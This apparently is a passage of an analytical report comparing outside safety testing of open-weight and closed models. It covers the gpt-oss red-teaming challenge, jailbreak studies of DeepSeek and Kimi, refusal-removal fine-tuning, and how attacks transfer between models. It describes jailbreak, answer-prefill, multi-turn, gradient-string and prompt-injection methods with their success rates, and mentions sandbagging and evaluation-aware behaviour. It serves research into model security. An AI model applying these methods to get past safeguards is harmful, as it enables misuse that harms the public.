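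Three outside reviewers examined the method: METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. METR (2025) reported that OpenAI had wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR considered six of its own 17 suggestions urgent and judged that OpenAI had adopted five of those six, including better training data and checks on whether the model was refusing a task or failing at it.

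OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for "High" capability. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not say what they were. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't check the conclusion that the model fell short, though they can check its scores. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had it remove one passage about an earlier draft before publication. METR was not reviewing the decision to release the weights.

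Hostile fine-tuning is the test in this case that most clearly requires access to the weights, and OpenAI ran it before any outsider had the model. Anyone could attempt it after the release, though few people have training software as good as OpenAI's.

### The first attacks

OpenAI announced gpt-oss at 10 a.m. Pacific time on 5 August, and within hours Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. Security firms made similar claims about the closed model GPT-5 within a day of its release that week, so the time to the first public claim differed little between the two.

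In a more careful early test, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab spent about 15 hours attacking gpt-oss-20b and judged it "exceptionally robust to black-box jailbreaks". They also developed an attack, prompted by a social media post, that worked on about 85% of harmful requests when they tried several wordings of each one. With manual prompting and retries, they got an answer to every request they attempted.

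The two results are compatible because the model resisted most of what the team tried but not an attack designed specifically for it. Roe and colleagues also counted any substantial harmful information as a success, even when the answer presented it as educational, and they say a stricter rule would have given a much lower rate. They don't say whether the 15 hours were one person's time or the whole team's, so the figure can't be compared with UK AISI's.

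The team either sent the attack as an ordinary user message and let the model write its own reasoning, or used grey-box access, an interface that accepts raw text, to write part of the reasoning themselves. They concentrated on ordinary messages because they considered them the more realistic threat, and the 85% figure comes from those tests.

Some protection remained after the jailbreak. When the model complied with requests for explicit sexual scenes, the text often became nonsensical, and Roe and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had filtered such material out of the training data. Other answers were detailed and well organised.

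### The Kaggle challenge

On release day, OpenAI launched its public challenge on Kaggle, a data science competition website. According to Turkmenportal, teams of up to five people had 21 days, until 26 August, to submit a single entry. A panel from OpenAI and other leading laboratories would choose ten winners, who would each receive $50,000.

OpenAI asked entrants for new vulnerabilities (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*). An entry could therefore cover any harmful behaviour that nobody had reported before, and a familiar jailbreak was unlikely to win. In this respect the challenge was more like the DEF CON event than Gray Swan's competitions.

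More than 5,900 people took part, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's announcement *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Teams of up to five people submitted just over 600 entries, so those teams can't have had many more than 3,000 members in total. A large share of the 5,900 probably signed up and submitted nothing.

OpenAI paid about $800 for each Kaggle entry it received, compared with less than $3 for each successful attack in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge. The two figures aren't directly comparable because a Kaggle entry was a research report that might describe several flaws, and several entries might describe the same one. The 600 entries could therefore contain more or fewer than 600 distinct flaws.

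### Which entries needed the weights

Two winning entries have detailed public accounts. Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui submitted one, which they later expanded with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT into *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that their attack won the contest, which presumably means it took one of the ten equal prizes. Researchers from University College London and Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, submitted the other (Holistic AI, 2025) and describe it in *Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

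Two honourable mentions are also public. *Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of attack. The fourth entrant, Nils Durner, wrote about the entry and the closing workshop, where 15 teams presented.

| Access used | What the entrants did with it | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Ye and colleagues got past the model's refusals | Winner |
| Prompts only | Wicaksono and colleagues attacked the model alone and inside an AI agent | Winner |
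| Prompts only | Chen and colleagues developed two of their four attacks | Honourable mention |
| Prompts only, apparently | Durner tested refusals, the instruction hierarchy and behaviour during evaluations | Honourable mention |
| Published chat format | Chen and colleagues developed one attack | Honourable mention |
| Activations | Ye and colleagues explained why their prompt attack worked | Winner |
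| Gradients | Chen and colleagues developed one attack | Honourable mention |
| Fine-tuning | None of the four teams reported using it | – |

The table covers two of the ten winners and two honourable mentions, less than 1% of all entries. The sample is also skewed towards high-ranking entries. According to MCML, Chen's team finished in the top 20, and the judges probably favoured entries that explained a flaw as well as demonstrating it. Those entries are more likely than others to use a model's internals, so the table may overstate how often entrants used the weights.

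At least two other papers are connected with the challenge, though their place in the judging is unclear. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) is Lin, Lu and colleagues' translation of their own red-teaming write-up, and reports several kinds of failure found with a systematic testing tool. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (2025) cites the challenge and covers a kind of weakness that people can look for by prompting in another language.

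### Findings made with prompts alone

Wicaksono and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and kept the 38 that gpt-oss-20b refused when asked directly. Another model then rewrote each of these up to four times, adjusting to the answers it received, and got a harmful answer to 15 (39%).

They next placed the model inside an agent that analysed sales for an online shop. The agent had six parts and took 29 steps to complete a set of ordinary tasks. At each step, the team inserted the 15 prompts that had already worked. Prompts inserted as a user's message succeeded 57% of the time on average. Success rates ranged from 13% to 87% depending on the step.

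The team also retried 15 of the requests that had failed against the model alone, this time inside the agent, and some succeeded. Holistic AI reports that one instruction worked 67% of the time inside the agent and never outside it. The success rates may be somewhat high for general use, because the team set the model to reason as little as possible, which it expected to weaken the safeguards.

To find these failures, the team needed a record of the agent's steps and control over the messages it received, both of which a developer building an agent on a closed model normally has. As the team describes them, the attacks did not require looking inside gpt-oss or changing it.

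Durner's entry dealt partly with sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. Durner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes inconsistent behaviour when the model appears to recognise an evaluation, and reports that the jury praised this work. Durner also found that the model followed the instruction hierarchy unreliably. OpenAI knew of this general weakness before the challenge opened, and had reported in the model card that gpt-oss did worse than o4-mini on tests of the instruction hierarchy. Durner's results may have added new cases.

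### A prompt attack explained with activations

Ye and Cui found a prompt attack that also worked on closed models, and then used gpt-oss's activations to explain it. The attack is black-box and needs only one message. The later paper tested it on 313 harmful requests and six models, the two gpt-oss models and four closed ones. The models had complied with at most 4% of such requests when asked directly or with standard jailbreaks. With the attack, both gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three versions of GPT-5 complied with between 17% and 52%.

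Ye and colleagues also tried to make AI agents send a secret file to an outside server while summarising a web page. An ordinary attack nearly always failed, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. The new attack worked 56% to 70% of the time on every model.

These tests didn't require the weights, but the team used the weights to find out why the attack worked. It trained simple classifiers on the activations of gpt-oss and two other open models, then used them to score the attack text before the model began its answer. Across 626 attempts on harmful requests, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest-scoring group. In 1,000 attempts against agents, the rates were 2% and 70%.

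A tester who sees only a model's answers can count how often an attack succeeds but can't easily tell why. Earlier studies had shown that models obey text they should ignore, but the outputs alone didn't show whether the models had failed to recognise the text as untrusted or had recognised it and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise it. They think developers could use such scores to detect attacks early, or to check whether a new defence fixes the weakness or only teaches the model to spot familiar attacks.

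The attack also works on o4-mini and GPT-5, so the same explanation probably applies to them, but the team could not confirm this because it could not examine their activations. The models it did examine were fairly small, and the team leaves larger ones to future work.

### Four attacks with different access

Chen and colleagues developed one attack that needed gradients, one that needed the published chat format, and two that needed only prompts and also worked on closed models. They tested them on 1,883 harmful requests from five benchmarks. Success rates varied by benchmark:

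| Access needed | Success rate on gpt-oss-20b | How the team ran the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 67–75% | Its own copy |
| Published chat format | 57–70% | A hosted service |
| Prompts only, first attack | 63–73% | A hosted service |
| Prompts only, second attack | 88–92% | A hosted service |

These rates count success loosely. They average four ways of judging success, one of which only checks whether an answer contains typical refusal words. Another counts an answer as harmful if it scores above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team's average harm scores, which account for how specific and harmful the answers were, are lower. The most successful attack scored between 65 and 78 out of 100 on the hosted gpt-oss-20b.

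There is some doubt about how to classify that attack. The team's project page, *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-based Safety Guardrails*, lists it as needing the chat format, but the latest version of the paper treats it as an attack that works without special access. Two later tests support the paper's classification. The attack still worked on 85% of the requests in one benchmark after the team stripped the format's special markers from the input. It also had some success on closed models, whose markers the team did not control.

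Chen and colleagues tried both prompt-only attacks on three closed models, GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 100 harmful requests. The attacks were much less effective than on the hosted gpt-oss-20b, where they scored 53 and 72 out of 100 for harm. Scores on the closed models ranged from 42 on GPT-5.4-nano to 14 on Claude Opus 4.8. The team emphasises that every closed model remained vulnerable, but a score of 14 means that most answers were refusals or contained little that was harmful.

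The gradient attack succeeded less often than the better prompt attack, but it helped explain the weakness. Its automated search arrived at inputs that contained none of the format's special markers, so the team concluded that removing such markers would not fix the model. When the team later tested this directly, three simple defences reduced the format-based attack's success rate almost to zero, but a modified version of the attack then succeeded on 38% to 50% of requests.

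In the same paper, the team copied activations between a run in which the model refused and one in which it complied. This changed the outcome for all 50 prompts the team tried. The result is stronger evidence of a cause than correlations like those found by Ye and colleagues, which can't establish causation alone. Copying activations requires access to the weights.

### What the gpt-oss weights added

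The published entries contain little evidence that access to the weights exposed new kinds of failure. Only one attack in the sample needed gradients, and the same team got past the same safeguards more often with prompts. The other documented attacks either worked through an ordinary interface or depended on the chat format, which OpenAI could have published without the weights.

None of the four teams reported fine-tuning the model, but this doesn't mean that fine-tuning was difficult or unimportant. Removing a model's refusals by further training was already well known, and OpenAI had published its own version of the experiment, so an entry that did it would have struggled to meet the novelty requirement. The contest was therefore a poor way to count failures that depend on access to the weights, however serious.

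Entrants also benefited from seeing the model's reasoning, which a company could show to outsiders while keeping the weights on its own servers. Roe and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they designed their attack, and they warn that showing it helps researchers understand a model but can also guide attackers. Some of what people found in gpt-oss may therefore have depended on reading its reasoning.

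Ye and Cui's attack broke the closed model o4-mini about as often as it broke gpt-oss, so people with access only to o4-mini could in principle have found the same weakness. They might have taken longer, because they could not read o4-mini's full reasoning. Nobody tested this, and a test would need a second group of equally skilled people who had never seen gpt-oss.

Access to the weights helped most clearly in explaining why attacks worked. Ye and colleagues and Chen's team needed activations to investigate this, and OpenAI's interface for o4-mini doesn't provide them. Their explanations could also help developers of closed models, which appear to share the same weaknesses.

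Open weights plausibly make testing cheaper too, but this is harder to document because none of these teams published its costs. The experiments were large. Wicaksono and colleagues inserted 15 prompts at 29 steps in at least two ways, which makes at least 870 attempts, not counting their other tests. Chen and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,883 requests and repeated each comparison three times, which makes nearly 40,000 answers for each gpt-oss model if they ran every request. Nobody can suspend a team's account or limit its requests when it runs a private copy of the model. But Chen's team also ran many of its tests through a hosted service, so low prices and a tolerant host can provide some of the same benefit.

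The prize money and the rules probably mattered as well. The gpt-oss challenge had a prize fund 20 times as large as the top prize in OpenAI's private bounty for ChatGPT agent, and anyone could enter. OpenAI could have offered the same terms for a closed model, and hundreds of teams might still have entered. But it could not easily have imposed the private bounty's secrecy rules on people who already had gpt-oss.

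## Outside testing of DeepSeek and Kimi models

OpenAI paid people to attack gpt-oss, but most open-weight models are released without prizes for attacking them, including those from DeepSeek and Moonshot (the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models). Anyone may test these models, but the best documented tests come from a fairly small group: Cisco (a technology company that sells AI security products), FAR.AI, two government institutes and a few individuals.

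### The first tests of DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Thirteen days later, Fortune published *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025), which reported Cisco's claim that all its jailbreak attempts against DeepSeek had worked.

FAR.AI published its own results, *Illusory Safety* (2025), the next day. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tried a dozen jailbreaks on R1 and three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their verdict was milder than Cisco's. R1 seemed somewhat less robust than the closed models, especially on non-violent crimes such as fraud and hacking, but most of the jailbreaks left many refusals in place. The ranking of the models also varied considerably between jailbreaks.

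The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a larger comparison on 30 September 2025. The most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested was R1-0528, which was then four months old. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted by a third party.

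CAISI was acting on a White House plan to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. Testing with a single jailbreak can also exaggerate the gap between models, as FAR.AI's results suggest. The US models in the evaluation included gpt-oss, whose weights are public, so CAISI was comparing US and Chinese models rather than open and closed ones.

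### Cisco's study of eight open-weight models

Cisco published another, broader study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, in November 2025. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight open-weight models. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, pursue 96 harmful aims in conversations that averaged five to ten turns, changing its approach in response to the target's answers. The paper reports 499 conversations in total, which is too few to cover 96 aims and five strategies on eight models, so the number is probably per model.

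| Model | Success with a single prompt | Success in a conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
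| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 |

Chang and colleagues say conversations succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, though their own figures give ratios between 1.7 and 8.5. Some of that advantage may come from having more tries. Single prompts succeeded 13% of the time on average, and conversations 64%. Five to ten independent tries at 13% each would produce at least one success 50% to 75% of the time. This is only a rough check, because turns in a conversation aren't independent and the two tests used different requests.

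GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether its own attacks had worked, and Chang and colleagues warn that it may have counted some failed attacks as successes and some successful ones as failures. They credit Gemma's low figure in conversations to Google's attention to safety. Gemma 3 1B is also a very small model, and it may sometimes have failed to do what the attacker asked because it lacked the ability.

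The whole study was black-box. Cisco's testing product sent prompts and collected answers, partly through APIs and partly on local copies, without using the models' activations or gradients or training them further. Cisco could have run the same test on closed models but didn't include any, so the study can't show whether open-weight models are worse than closed ones at resisting attacks made through conversation.

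### Three jailbreaks of DeepSeek V4-Pro

Cisco and CAISI did not report how long their attacks took to prepare, but FAR.AI did when it tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the strongest DeepSeek model of spring 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. But three jailbreaks succeeded on 98% to 100% of the requests in every domain, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

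The quickest jailbreak took about 15 minutes and worked on every request. Someone had shared it on social media for an older model, DeepSeek V3.2, and FAR.AI reused it unchanged. The second took about 45 minutes to develop and needed control of the system prompt. The third took about 150 minutes and also required the attacker to write the beginning of the model's answer. The second and third each worked on 99.6% of requests. These times are of the same order as the 20 minutes UK AISI reported for open-weight models.

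FAR.AI ran all three through DeepSeek's official API and did not need its own copy of the model. The first two require only prompts, since developers who use an API can normally write both the system prompt and the user's message. The third requires a form of grey-box access that DeepSeek sells to its customers. A company that hosts a closed model can withhold that access, but anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model already has it.

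The reused jailbreak counts against the second half of Linus's Law, the idea that somebody will fix a bug once people have seen it. A member of the public had found and published this flaw at no cost to DeepSeek, but V4-Pro still had it. DeepSeek can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, but it could have trained V4-Pro to resist the prompt before releasing it, or blocked the prompt on its own API afterwards, as developers of closed models do. The open weights had little to do with either the discovery of the flaw or the failure to act on it.

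### Kimi models before and after the weights

Moonshot now releases its largest models through its own app and API first, and publishes the weights some days later. Until then, outsiders can test the models only as they would closed ones.

Kimi K3 became available on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, a week after launch and before the weights were due. The test mainly measured the model's hacking ability, and Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models by a wide margin. But its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network, and it completed all 32 steps of that attack in one of ten attempts.

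After the weights were released, testers could examine the model without Moonshot's own protections. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 10 August 2026) compared the version Moonshot hosts, which runs behind a filter, with the official weights running without a filter on another company's servers. Such a comparison can separate the model's trained-in safeguards from the ones its host adds. However, the unfiltered version also had its step-by-step reasoning turned off, so either the missing filter or the missing reasoning could account for a difference in behaviour.

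Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. Users can't switch this kind of protection off like a filter, but someone with the weights and suitable data could try to train the missing skills back in.

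FAR.AI again published the main public finding of the following month, on 9 November. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly. When they started its answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The attack worked in every domain they tested, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

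Access to the weights does little to explain why this took only five days. Outsiders had been able to use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot for 12 days before Moonshot published the weights, and FAR.AI had used the same kind of attack on DeepSeek V4-Pro in May. The weights matter more after an attack is found, because hosting companies can stop customers from writing the start of an answer, but people who run their own copies can keep doing it indefinitely.

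Few people can run their own copies, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a "3T-class" model (about three trillion parameters). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, more than 90 times as much as gpt-oss-20b. Many outsiders will therefore use the model through someone else's servers, as Agarwal did with Kimi K3, and will have only the access that the hosting company allows.

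### How soon the tests came

| Model | Available from | Published test of its safeguards | Days between | What the testers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | Cisco, reported on 2 February 2025 | 13 | Jailbreak prompts |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | 125 | Jailbreak prompts |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | By the end of April 2026 | FAR.AI, 11 May 2026 | At least 11 | Prompts, and in one attack the start of the answer |
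| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | CAISI, 8 July 2026 | 22 | Prompts, on a downloaded copy |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | 7 | Ordinary hacking tasks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | FAR.AI, 9 November 2026 | 17 | The start of the answer |

Testers work for some time before they publish, so they must have found these failures earlier than the dates suggest. The table also leaves out hobbyists, who posted a working jailbreak for DeepSeek V3.2 on social media while that model was current. Even so, the delays are longer than for GPT-5, which three security groups claimed to have broken within a day of release, so a famous closed model can attract attention faster than an open one.

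Some official evaluations of open-weight models don't test their safeguards. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4-Pro on its own servers in April and published a report on 1 May that covered only capability and cost. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, published five weeks after Moonshot released the model on 6 November 2025, also included no test of safeguards against misuse. Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee many outside testers either, and K2 Thinking had attracted few users by then. In the first month after release, people downloaded it from Hugging Face a tenth as often as R1 and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss.

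Testers don't always know about one another's work either. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (14 July 2026), which the cloud company commissioned from the firm Superagent, says that independent studies of open-weight models "barely exist" and calls itself the first public one on these three. FAR.AI had published its jailbreaks of V4-Pro two months earlier, and CAISI had included V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 in its safeguard tests the week before. Ubicloud's study found that Claude Opus 4.8 resisted an automated attacker much better than the three open models did, and it attributes part of the gap to what the models reveal in their written reasoning.

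### Removing refusals from open-weight models

To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded it along with V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 and ran all three on its own servers. This kept the versions from changing during the test and avoided any filters a host might have added. CAISI warns that the companies' own APIs might give different results. It attacked the models using only prompts.

According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. It refused none of ten longer tasks that involved writing exploits without a stated malicious purpose. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals.

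The clearest finding on these models that depends on access to the weights is that refusals can be removed cheaply. A team from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University, Imperial College London and other institutions evaluated Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight Moonshot model. According to *Kimi K2.5*, an automatically written summary of the study on dev.to, one tester spent less than $500 on computing and about ten hours retraining the model, which reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 5% while preserving its core abilities.

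*Guardrails Under Test*, a pilot study of terrorist misuse from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, also reports that models' guardrails generally performed poorly. It found almost no guardrails on "abliterated" open-weight models, meaning those whose refusals someone had removed.

*White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model* found that adjusting Kimi K2.5's activations while it ran was much less effective against its refusals than against its political bias. This result comes from a single researcher using fairly cheap techniques, and the retraining of the same model for under $500 suggests that its refusals were not hard to remove by other means.

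Researchers showed in 2023 that further training could remove a model's refusals, so repeating this on each new open-weight model mostly confirms a known result. A new test also measures how much the removal costs and how much of the model's ability survives. These findings help a developer decide whether to release its next model, but the developer can't use them to repair the one already published.

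### Fine-tuning closed models

Someone without a model's weights can sometimes retrain it too. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have let customers fine-tune some of their closed models. The customer submits examples, and the company trains a private version of the model on them. The company keeps the weights and can inspect the examples first.

Two weeks after R1's release, FAR.AI compared the two routes in *Illusory Safety*. It retrained a smaller open-weight model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It also used the companies' own services to fine-tune three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each the strongest that its company then let customers fine-tune. Before the training, all four models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6% for harmfulness. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and seldom refused.

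Such scores can be misleading. One version of the DeepSeek model scored more than 93%, but when Murphy and colleagues read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers were much worse. They instead reported a different version, whose answers they had checked and found detailed.

FAR.AI's full paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), followed in July 2025 and covered newer closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The training again brought the models close to the maximum harmfulness score. OpenAI screened customers' training examples, as did Amazon's service for Claude 3 Haiku, but the team got past both. Google's service did no screening. Three of the four OpenAI models the team checked on a general knowledge test did about as well after the training as before, while GPT-4.1 mini got worse. In several cases the newer models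 were more vulnerable than the older ones.

Fine-tuning jobs on closed models cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Jobs on open-weight models averaged 15 minutes on high-end graphics processors. Model size probably explains part of the difference in time, since the team's detailed experiments on open models used small ones with eight billion parameters.

Removing refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro on one's own hardware requires the weights, but removing them from GPT-4o took only an account and about $50. In FAR.AI's tests, removing refusals depended on permission to retrain the model. Publishing the weights gives everyone that permission, but a company can also sell it. Classifying every retrained model as "open weights" would therefore overstate what the weights add.

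The closed developers kept several options that DeepSeek gave up. They could choose which models customers could fine-tune, and the strongest one Anthropic offered was Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of its generation. They could also close a customer's account or end the service. In February 2025 Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks they had used, though they did not expect it to stop more sophisticated ones. They also wrote that developers barely seemed to be trying.

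Prompt tests may also help predict how harmful a model could become after fine-tuning. In the July paper, jailbreaks that worked better as prompts tended to produce more harmful models when the team trained on them. Murphy and colleagues suggest that developers could use prompt tests, which take few resources, to decide which fine-tuning attacks to defend against first. They caution that they had few data points, particularly for jailbreaks that were strong as prompts alone.

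## Attacks developed on open models and tried on closed ones

Public weights could help people find flaws in closed models as well as open ones. Retraining an open-weight model changes only the retrained copy, but anyone can paste a text attack into another model. A researcher who has a model's weights can compute its gradients, use them to build such an attack, and try it on a closed model, whose gradients only its developer can compute. If these attacks often work on closed models, counting only the failures found in open models would understate what public weights add.

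### The attack strings of 2023

The best early evidence for this argument came from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method called GCG. At the time, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand. GCG instead used gradients to estimate which changes to a string would make a model more likely to comply. The strings looked like gibberish, and a user could add the same one to many different harmful requests.

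"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" describes an automated search for strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, can make a model comply. The search used small open models, two sizes of Vicuna and one of Guanaco. On Vicuna, the method produced harmful behaviour for 99 of 100 requests. The strings also worked on closed models not used in the search, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2% on Claude.

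Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the strings worked so well on OpenAI's models. If so, some of the transfer depended on this relationship and would not occur between unrelated models.

The team used public models to find a new kind of flaw, showed that it affected closed products, and shared its early results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. This is close to what supporters of open weights promise, which is that outsiders will find flaws and report them to the companies that can fix them.

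### What gradient attacks have achieved since

Later attempts to repeat the result on newer closed models have mostly failed. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used GCG to build one string on Vicuna. It worked on 30% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4% to Gemini 1.5 Flash, and none to GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 2 Flash. Their own improved gradient method worked on every request to three open models and 82% of those to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on only 4% to 8% of those to the other three closed models.

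The tests differ in the model versions, the number of strings and the scoring, so the fall since 2023 doesn't measure how much the companies' defences improved. Xu and colleagues had people confirm each success. Scoring especially affects the results for gradient attacks, because they usually aim for an answer that begins by agreeing. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that checking only for such an opening greatly overstates success compared with having another model judge the answer's meaning.

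Transfer has been even weaker against AI agents. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, built GCG strings for indirect prompt injection on the small open model Qwen3-4B, then tried the successful ones on seven other models. Success rates were 22% to 36% on larger Qwen3 models, including one with 235 billion parameters. They were at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

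The Qwen results suggest that a difference in size matters less than a difference in developer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead attributes the weak effect of its attack images on closed models to the gap in size between those models and the open model used to build the images, which had seven billion parameters. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 26% of requests with the images and 24% without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers to 20% with the images and 30% without them. The team lacked the computing power to check the size explanation with a larger open model.

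The best recent transfer of gibberish strings to older closed models came from a method that uses no gradients. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) describes making random changes to a string and keeping those that raise the probability of the wanted answer, which requires grey-box access to a model's word probabilities. The method can attack several models at once even if they divide text into tokens differently, which gradient methods struggle to do. Strings built on several open models together succeeded on 51% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro (12.5% for GCG) and 22% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo (19.5% for GCG). The team allowed up to 20 strings per request, which makes its rates look higher than those of a single-string test.

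### Where transfer stands in 2026

Attacks written in ordinary language transfer much better than GCG strings. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks on the open model Qwen3-8B and reused the successful ones on two closed models. These attacks worked on 64% of requests to o4-mini and 71% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GCG strings prepared on the same open model worked on 2% and 3%. Both closed models dated from spring 2025, about a year before the study appeared in May 2026.

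Lin and colleagues used Qwen3-8B's weights to measure its attention, which indicates how heavily the model draws on each earlier word as it writes. They found that successful jailbreaks had a distinctive attention pattern. They then trained a program to choose how to rewrite prompts, rewarding it when the pattern appeared.

Much of the success on closed models was possible without the attention signal. Two existing methods that work from prompts and visible reasoning had success rates between 43% and 52% on the same closed models. When the team replaced the attention signal in its own method with a rating from GPT-4, which requires only the model's answers, success on Qwen3-8B fell from 96% to 88%. The team reports this comparison only for the open model, so it is unclear how much the attention signal helped against o4-mini or Gemini.

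Once trained, the method was also fast, taking 11 seconds per successful attack on Qwen3-8B, compared with 25 seconds for the better of the two existing methods and nearly two hours for GCG. But training took about 15 hours, so an attacker would need almost 4,000 successful jailbreaks before the 14 seconds saved on each made up for it.

The highest transfer rates to newer closed models come from a search that used only prompts. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for jailbreaks of gpt-oss-120b and succeeded on 90% of 50 harmful requests. They then sent the 40 attacks that had produced the most harmful answers, unchanged, to closed models. The attacks worked 70% of the time on GPT-5 and on Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

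Seven of the 40 attacks succeeded on Opus 4.7. The team had picked its strongest attacks, so one chosen at random would probably do worse. Google's model was as vulnerable as GPT-5, so the transfer can't be mainly due to GPT-5 and gpt-oss having the same developer. Ye and Cui's attack on gpt-oss, which also needed only prompts, worked on several closed models.

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found much higher success rates for gradient attacks than Hofer and colleagues did, though the closed models in its main comparison also dated from 2025. It used the gradients of Qwen2.5-14B to improve ordinary-language jailbreaks. At best, the improved jailbreaks worked 43.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 35.6% on GPT-4.1 and 25.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

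Some of that success probably came from the starting prompts, which a language model had written without gradients. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model the team tested with both sets of prompts, the starting prompts worked 21% of the time and the versions improved on Qwen worked 34% to 48% of the time. By that rough comparison, the gradients accounted for about 40% to 55% of the success.

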